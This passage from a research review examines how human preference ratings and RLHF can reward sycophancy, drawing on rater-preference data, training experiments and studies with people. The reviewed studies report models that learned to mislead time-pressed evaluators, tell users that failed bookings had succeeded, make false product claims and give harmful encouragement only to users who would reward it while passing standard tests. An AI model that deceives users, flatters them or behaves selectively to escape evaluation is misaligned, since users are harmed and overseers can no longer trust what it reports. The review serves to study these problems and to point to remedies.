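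The stricter measure is whether the answer agreed with something it should have challenged. Preferred answers did this more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Most pairs tied on this measure too. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

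Raters penalised the opposite mistake, challenging a valid claim, more heavily. When only one answer strongly challenged such a claim, Chatbot Arena voters preferred that answer about 26% of the time, and raters in the other two datasets about 40%. Disliking unfair criticism is reasonable, but a preference model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn from these choices that challenging users is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons and a model can still learn a broad association between agreement and reward.

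### Who was asked, and how

The overall margins combine very different kinds of conversation. The next table gives some of the margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues report by type of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
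| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7% |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, as in the first two rows. It is more worrying when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In one of the team's example conversations, a tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months and her daughter became ill, so she plans to open several accounts and wreck his ratings online. An assistant can sympathise and then either help her plan or point out that the extra reviews would be fake. In conversations with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, the lean was 2.3 points towards the less agreeable one.

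Neither figure is precise. The study leaves out categories with 100 comparisons or fewer but gives no error margins for the rest. In a category with just over 100 comparisons, chance could shift the figure by about 15 points. The true Community Alignment figure may well be zero. The study also sorts each conversation by its least valid claim, so the invalid claim and the moral one may not be the same. The contrast between the datasets is more convincing than either figure because it recurs in several categories.

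Language doesn't seem to explain it, since the English-language part of Community Alignment had an overall margin of just +0.7%. Annotators in the United States didn't consistently favour agreement either. They leaned towards more agreeable answers by 10.1 points when the user made an invalid factual claim, and away from them by 14.2 points when the user made a contested claim about themselves.

The instructions and the rater's position are more plausible explanations. Chatbot Arena voters are often judging advice about questions they typed themselves, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers are pretending to be the user. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward sycophancy more when they rate answers to their own requests. The margins on invalid moral claims, +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and +3.4% in HH-RLHF, fit that conjecture, but only partly, since HH-RLHF has the higher margin overall.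 The importance of the topic has no consistent effect. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The preference for agreement therefore depends partly on how a developer collects ratings, which the developer can change. The study can't show which part of the collection process matters, because the datasets differ in their raters, instructions, conversations and answers. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to different raters under different instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative pools of raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement mainly where users need correcting. Their favourable result for Community Alignment deserves an independent check, since three of the paper's nine authors also helped to create that dataset.

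Two other language models regraded many of the pairs as a check on whether the result depended on the grader. Every margin stayed positive, from +7.1% to +10.2% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and from +1.5% to +3.4% in Community Alignment. But any two graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more validating, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time. Random errors of this kind tend to shrink a margin, so the real preference could be somewhat larger than reported.

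*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similarly modest pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice drawn from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, the measure closest to inappropriate agreement. A good friend would often offer emotional validation, so a preference for it is weaker evidence of a fault. The published version covers four datasets and, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers.

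### Choices recorded once

All of these analyses treat a recorded choice as something the rater meant. Wu's experiment makes that harder to assume, because people rarely noticed when the page swapped their choice. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Nine people described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not objected to any swap at the time. Some of the written reasons fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen, which suggests that participants retained a trace of their first judgement.

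Wu argues that raters partly construct preferences while answering. The experiment is good evidence that people don't hold firmly to their choices, but a person can forget which of two answers they picked and still have picked it for a reason. Ordinary rating pipelines also don't swap anyone's answers. To find out whether the choices themselves are unstable, an experimenter would have to show people the same pair again later, without swapping their answers, and count how often they chose differently.

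Participants in the same study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Anthropic's researchers and its original raters had agreed 63% of the time. Many of the pairs are evidently close calls, where a pleasant tone could easily decide the rater's choice.

Wu also tested how unreliable ratings affect a preference model by flipping some HH-RLHF labels at random and training two small models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for one model, and flipping 33% halved it for the other. But the usual quality check, accuracy at predicting choices, fell by less than one point for the smaller model when 10% of the labels were flipped. When half the labels were wrong, which left no real preferences to learn, the smaller model's scores followed answer length more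 closely than before.

Randomly flipped labels weaken any preference in the ratings, including one for candour, and let surface features have more influence. They would not by themselves create a preference for agreement. Flips in the least clear-cut 30% of pairs did far more damage than the same number in the clearest pairs. Close calls are therefore a particular worry, since people probably hold those choices least firmly.

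Replacing human raters with language models does not obviously help. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, and nine of them almost never accepted the claim. But when the experimenter used explicit social pressure to make the models abandon their real choice, the median model did so 91% of the time.

The larger difficulty in using these datasets to study the gap between immediate approval and reflective endorsement is that they contain no later verdict from the same rater. A Chatbot Arena voter who liked the sympathetic answer about the fake reviews might have regretted the vote a week later or stood by it. Researchers have instead used a third party's opinion, usually that of a language model applying the researchers' definition. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and criticised it for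 not evaluating human perception, although sycophancy is about how people are treated. Preference records can show that raters sometimes favour an answer that an outside judge thinks they shouldn't, but finding out whether the raters would come to agree with the judge requires experiments that go back to the same people.

### A more recent preference model

Developers now train preference models on more than quick human choices, so results for Claude 2 may be out of date. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study, has since tested a newer preference model at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines "disempowering" answers, which could leave a user with false beliefs or which take over value judgements and personal decisions the user ought to make. For example, an assistant might declare someone's partner toxic and tell them to leave. The category overlaps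 with sycophancy but is broader, since an answer can take over a decision without flattering anyone.

To find prompts on which a model could easily go wrong, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times, and the team kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 marked which ones were disempowering. The team ran best-of-N sampling on these answers with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they added two artificial selectors, one that always avoided disempowering answers and one that always chose them.

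As N grew, the ordinary preference model neither lowered the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially. This is better than one might expect from Claude users' thumbs ratings, which were more positive than average for conversations with disempowering potential. But such a training signal would do little to remove the behaviour from an assistant that already takes over people's decisions.

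A flat average could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models. Measurement error is another possible reason for the flat line. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", and at other times for no apparent reason. Errors like these would make a real effect look smaller. The prompts were also synthetic and chosen to cause trouble, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

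### Agreement that ratings do not explain

Sycophancy in a finished assistant does not have to come from preference ratings. Sharma and colleagues noticed in 2023 that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three sycophancy tests to compare open models before and after preference training. They studied three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training.

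After supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned from example requests with written answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test, while SmolLM3 did so on none. Like the Meta results, this suggests that the particular preference data and training recipe matter more than the use of preferences in general.

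In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. They found that raw language models seldom abandon a stated answer when a user objects, while every version with further training does. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that raw models gave up correct answers in well over half of cases. The two teams used different measures, and raw models are hard to test because they tend to continue the text rather than hold a conversation. Neither result requires that this behaviour begin with preference training. Ratings could still influence it indirectly if some of the example answers used in training came from assistants that had learned from ratings.

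The content of a conversation can further increase a trained model's tendency to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each designed to elicit agreement with a claim that didn't deserve it, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

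The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who invited criticism and 34% from users who plainly didn't want it. Raters' preferences followed a similar pattern. When the claim was valid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 13.4 points if the user seemed open to disagreement and by 21.8 points if not. For unverifiable claims about the user's own experience, the margins were 5.3 and 17.2 points respectively.

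## Training experiments: what optimising for immediate ratings produces

Records of which answers people chose don't show what an assistant learns from training on them. Several research teams have studied this by training open models on such choices and comparing each model before and after. When the teams knew the correct answer or the outcome of the advice, they could also check whether quality rose along with approval.

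### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

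The team trained the reading model once with a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This was similar to how people in a pilot study had checked programs, by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

Forty-five people then judged the answers without knowing whether a model had written them before or after its training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

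| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific preferences | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three experiments, so the models had mostly become better at winning approval. After training with the task-specific preference model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

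Their comments suggest why. Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot because it cited irrelevant evidence, or defended one answer and finished with the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more plausible and the argument stayed consistent. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

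When the team rewarded models for being correct rather than seeming correct, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This control indicates that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments had no opinion to defend, and nobody was flattering them. They approved wrong answers because they did not know a relevant fact and had little time to find it. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test how the results would change with more or less capable evaluators.

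### Thumbs-ups from simulated users

Users often describe themselves at length, which gives a model information to adapt to that it doesn't get from an anonymous evaluator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might do with that information if its reward came from users.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users played by a language model, which also gave the feedback. The researchers then retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks and does not need a rater to compare two answers.

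The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Others were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying a first cigarette. A third group asked political questions that hinted at their views, and the rest wanted to book a ticket through a tool that kept failing.

Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. It left out the risks when undecided users asked for advice. It also told people that failed bookings had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated it well when they thought they had a ticket. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

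Many people in real therapy-like conversations would reward honest advice, so the team repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. A tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of including none of the 2% who rewarded harm. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every user in training had rewarded harm, and they showed no change when only 2% had.

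The team tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the assistant's scores on standard tests but had little effect on how it treated vulnerable users. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped claiming false successes and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

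Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users, including the ones who reward harm, and they concede that the set-up with undecided users was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how many people give them. The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The study also included optimisation over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than optimising over one or two steps had. So the study doesn't test whether a system would gradually change what a user wants.

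### Rating before and after the outcome

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation would withdraw the rating on reaching the airport. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested hindsight feedback as a remedy for this kind of mistake. They simulated the outcomes because real ones can take weeks and may hurt someone.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

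$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the feature a customer needs, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well things can be expected to go if the world is in state *s* and the customer acts on *z*. Foresight value averages *EU*(*s*, *z*) using the customer's beliefs about *s*, written *b*, while hindsight value uses the beliefs of a separate simulator, written *w*.

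An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer more optimistic, without changing anything about the television. It cannot raise the hindsight value this way, provided the simulator's view of the product does not depend on what the assistant claimed. The simulator may still be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing the television to the customer.

Their main test was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature and chooses among three options, each with a price and eight listed features. The listing may describe a feature positively or negatively, or leave it unspecified. The assistant sees the full listing, but the customer has to ask about features and, in some versions, prices. The customer's utility is

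$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they buy nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of any suitable item}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the item is suitable} \end{cases}$$

All of the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model, rather than from people. It played a customer who visited two shops, decided what to buy in each and said which shop gave more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it chose between the shops right after the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement, and with *oracle hindsight* it received the full information. The team collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and did the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

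### One purchase under both kinds of feedback

One of the study's customers needed an 8K television and wanted the cheapest one. Television A had 8K and cost $1,860, B cost $1,010 with no resolution listed, and C had 8K and cost $1,438. The customer could not see the prices or features.

The assistant trained on immediate feedback said B was the cheapest option with 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended C. If an unlisted feature counts as missing, the utility is −1 for buying B and 1438/1438 = 1 for buying C. Buying A would have given 1438/1860, or about 0.77.

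Suppose the customer believes either assistant with probability *p*. They then expect a utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1, from whichever television they buy. At 95% belief, they expect 0.9 from either one. The false recommendation also seems to save $428, so a customer comparing the two conversations has good reason to prefer it, but they prefer the other once they learn the outcome.

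In another of the study's examples, no option had 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The table uses the same formula and assumes that the customer believes a claim with 95% probability and buys nothing if told that nothing is suitable.

| Advice | Customer's forecast | Utility once the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|
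| "B is the cheapest with 8K" (false) | 0.9 | −1 |
| "C is the cheapest with 8K" (true) | 0.9 | 1 |
| "A and C have 8K" (false, none does) | 0.9 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to be dishonest is strongest in the last two rows. There, a truthful assistant can only give disappointing news, so users give higher immediate ratings to an assistant that promises something better.

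After training on immediate feedback with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average utility was −0.71. An unsuitable purchase scores no lower than −1 and every other outcome scores at least zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. Direct preference optimisation produced a similar contrast, with a utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for partial hindsight, and so did training Llama-3-8B on the restaurant and course tasks.

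Partial hindsight did not make the assistants fully honest. A customer shopping for a dishwasher needed adjustable racks, which option A offered at $950 and option B at $770. One assistant trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. That purchase has a utility of 770/950, about 0.81, but the customer learned only that A had the right racks, not that B had them for less, and so had no reason to give the assistant a lower rating.

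Hindsight also has to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If such a rater sees *N* further steps of the outcome, the difference in value on which they base their choice is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *r* is the benefit or harm at a single step. If *r* ranges from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. In the shop, one step reveals whether the television has 8K. To rate advice about the sister's message, a simulator would have to predict weeks of her brother's behaviour. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

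### People using the trained assistants

Liang and colleagues next tested two of their trained assistants on 200 people in the United States, recruited online. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a short menu, read replies the assistant had generated earlier, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to return the item, which the researchers counted as regret.

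| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned how their purchases turned out. Among those who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no detectable relation to that outcome. A company that recorded only first ratings would have had no sign that one assistant was costing its customers much more.

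The near tie also complicates the result, because people did not clearly prefer the first assistant, which the simulated customers' feedback had pushed towards false claims. The study doesn't test how that assistant would have behaved if people had supplied the training feedback.

Liang and colleagues checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a reasonable stand-in for people. They took ten scenarios from the training set and asked 30 people to visit both shops in each and pick the better one. The majority agreed with the model all ten times, and the model's purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were 74%, ten matches out of ten would happen about one time in 20. A majority vote also doesn't show how divided the 30 people were.

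The study gives firmer evidence about AI raters. Replacing people with a capable language model did not remove the incentive to mislead, because the model playing the customer couldn't check the claims either. The scale used to measure its satisfaction reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", yet assistants that made false claims scored close to the maximum. The same model gave much better feedback once it knew the outcome. The problem in this task was that the rater lacked information at the time, and human and AI raters can both lack the same information.

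The shopping task is much less informative about how people feel on reflection. Participants pursued an assigned goal, had no money at stake, and finished in about five minutes. They had no work of their own that they wanted praised, their values didn't change, and their "reflection" consisted of learning one fact. After training on the shopping task with immediate feedback, the assistant's score on a separate sycophancy test worsened only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.700, and hindsight training improved it to 0.667.

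### Training for warmth without ratings

An assistant can also start agreeing with users more without being rewarded for it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations with language models rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies by supervised fine-tuning, with no ratings or preference model, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

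The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The estimated overall increase was 7.4 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. When the user expressed an emotion as well, the gap was 12.1 points.

Most of that 11-point gap was present when users stated no belief, so the user's false belief can account for less than half of it. The training seems to have made the models less accurate in general, as well as more willing to agree. Adding a sad remark to a question had a particularly large effect, widening the gap to 11.9 points without any false belief.

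Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

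*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study. The training examples could be as much at fault as warmth itself. Someone rewriting a blunt correction to sound kinder can easily weaken the correction too, even when instructed to keep the content.

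*Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Its abstract reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the preprint's average, so that range should not be read as the typical effect. In a press statement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate", which is not the same as a 30-percentage-point increase in errors.

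The result matters for ratings because *ELEPHANT* found more emotional validation in the answers that people preferred. Training on such preferences might produce an assistant that is warmer and corrects people less, even if no rater ever chose a false answer over a true one. This is plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test it because they did not train on preferences.

### What is there before preference training

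Each of these experiments starts with a model that already has some tendency to agree with the user. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models and found that the source of this tendency depends on whether the user puts a claim in the original question ("I think the answer is B") or objects after the model has answered.

For claims in the question, they measured how far ahead the model's own answer was of the suggested one, and how much of that lead the claim removed:

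$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{lead without the claim} - \text{lead with the claim}$$

The suggested answer can replace the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a raw model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 25%, a lead of about 0.7. A later version gives them 90% and 5%, a lead of about 2.9. A claim with a push of 1.5 will change the raw model's answer but not the later version's, although it moves both by the same amount. Later training made the leads of the models studied here roughly two to twenty times as large. Counting changed answers can therefore make a model look more independent when it is only more confident, including about its mistakes.

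Claims in the question already influenced every raw model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between kinds of claim for each model family and set of questions, and the direction of the difference was the same before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases.

Some of this influence comes from an option simply being mentioned, not from deference. A sentence such as "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the raw models, the professor's authority added only a little to the effect of a mention. After further training, it added considerably more in three of the families and about the same as before in the Llama-3.1 family.

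After further training, models were generally more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. The team grouped correct answers by how firmly the model held them. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models that the team could test gave up no more than 20% of the answers in nearly every group. The released versions gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative in the second message, versions with further training adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion was in the original question.

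Preference training had different effects in two model families. In Tülu-3, the version produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers gave way most often to a bare objection, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning through preference training to the final stage. Preference training also made the next generation, OLMo 3, more sycophantic in Yang and colleagues' tests.

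These findings don't conflict with the experiments of Wen, Williams and Liang and their colleagues, which used rewards that false or harmful answers could earn. The reward may have favoured correction in Tülu-3 and agreement in OLMo-2, although Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of either training recipe caused the difference.

Yao and colleagues' evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, mostly put to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and from conversations in which the user objects only once. A model that reasons before it answers, or one that advises someone over many messages, might behave differently. They would want a model that handles disagreement well to keep a high-confidence answer when the user objects without giving a reason, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when its confidence is lower. None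 of the 13 versions did all three, but at least one version did each.

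## Experiments and surveys with people: do they still want the flattering answer later?

Liang and colleagues asked their shoppers to rate the service again after learning how their purchases had turned out. Experiments on flattery have nearly always stopped after the first rating. They measure how much people like a flattering answer and how it influences them, but seldom whether the same people still want it a week later.

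### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). The comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that didn't explicitly take a side. That left a minority of the replies to the advice requests, a median of 885 per model.

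The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to mean percentage points. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and a chart shows the models' rates were on average 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. The human rate there is zero, because the researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had blamed, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The mean of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which matches the headline figure.

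The figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, though the article doesn't say so. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, more than twice the human rate. A 48% increase would have given only 58%. The average also includes the harmful actions, for which the main article gives no human rate. The human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend's advice.

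In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel described on Reddit, where the forum had blamed the post's author. They read a reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version in points on roughly seven-point scales.

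| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
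| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrel. Half apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. A warmer tone had no detectable effect on how far the reply swayed people's judgement of the quarrel. Telling them that the reply came from a human rather than an AI system had no detectable effect either, although they trusted the supposed human more. People often called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair".

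### Whose verdict the harm rests on

The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery. The other assistant told people that they had behaved badly, so some of each difference may come from criticism lowering their confidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

Lujain Ibrahim, who led the warmth-training experiments, later worked with Cheng and others on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic assistant or a more neutral one, which used a second model call to remove any validating language. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective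 less. The *Science* article measured different outcomes, so the two results can both be right, but the effect of affirmation alone looks less certain than the table suggests.

A larger problem for the question of reflective endorsement is that participants filled in the questionnaire straight after the exchange, according to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They then read a debriefing which explained that the researchers had assigned the assistant's stance and that it was not a real judgement of them. They gave no second rating after reading it.

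The study shows people liking an answer whose effects the researchers consider harmful. Most readers will probably agree with them about the imagined quarrels, where a whole forum had blamed the person. The live conversations are harder to judge because the researchers asked for ambiguous disputes and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Others may have been in the position of the sister who sent the accusing message, and would have wanted a different answer a week later. The data do not show which participants were in which position.

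### Rewarding flattery or penalising candour

People might prefer a sycophantic assistant to a critical one because they enjoy flattery or because they dislike criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, separated these explanations by including an ordinary assistant, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. They compared it with three other personas of the same model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one mildly sycophantic, and one strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

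Participants rated the accuracy-first persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the ordinary one. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing a different answer, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. So the ordinary persona already gave in often, and additional flattery didn't measurably improve ratings. Each study had only about 50 people per persona, which may have been too few to detect a modest preference for extra flattery. The emails were equally good whichever persona gave the feedback.

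The persona also made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, although those who talked with the accuracy-first persona were more likely to become less confident. Rathje and colleagues had found a stronger effect in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. As Naveed and Fain summarise it, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If that is right, people's later judgements of these conversations are harder to interpret, because people who have become more certain have less reason to reconsider the conversation that made them so.

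### Trials lasting weeks

Repeated ratings over several weeks can show whether an assistant's appeal lasts. Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial of extended chatbot use, cited in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) as a study of chatbots' psychological effects. The trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to approval because it tracked liking, attachment and wellbeing separately.

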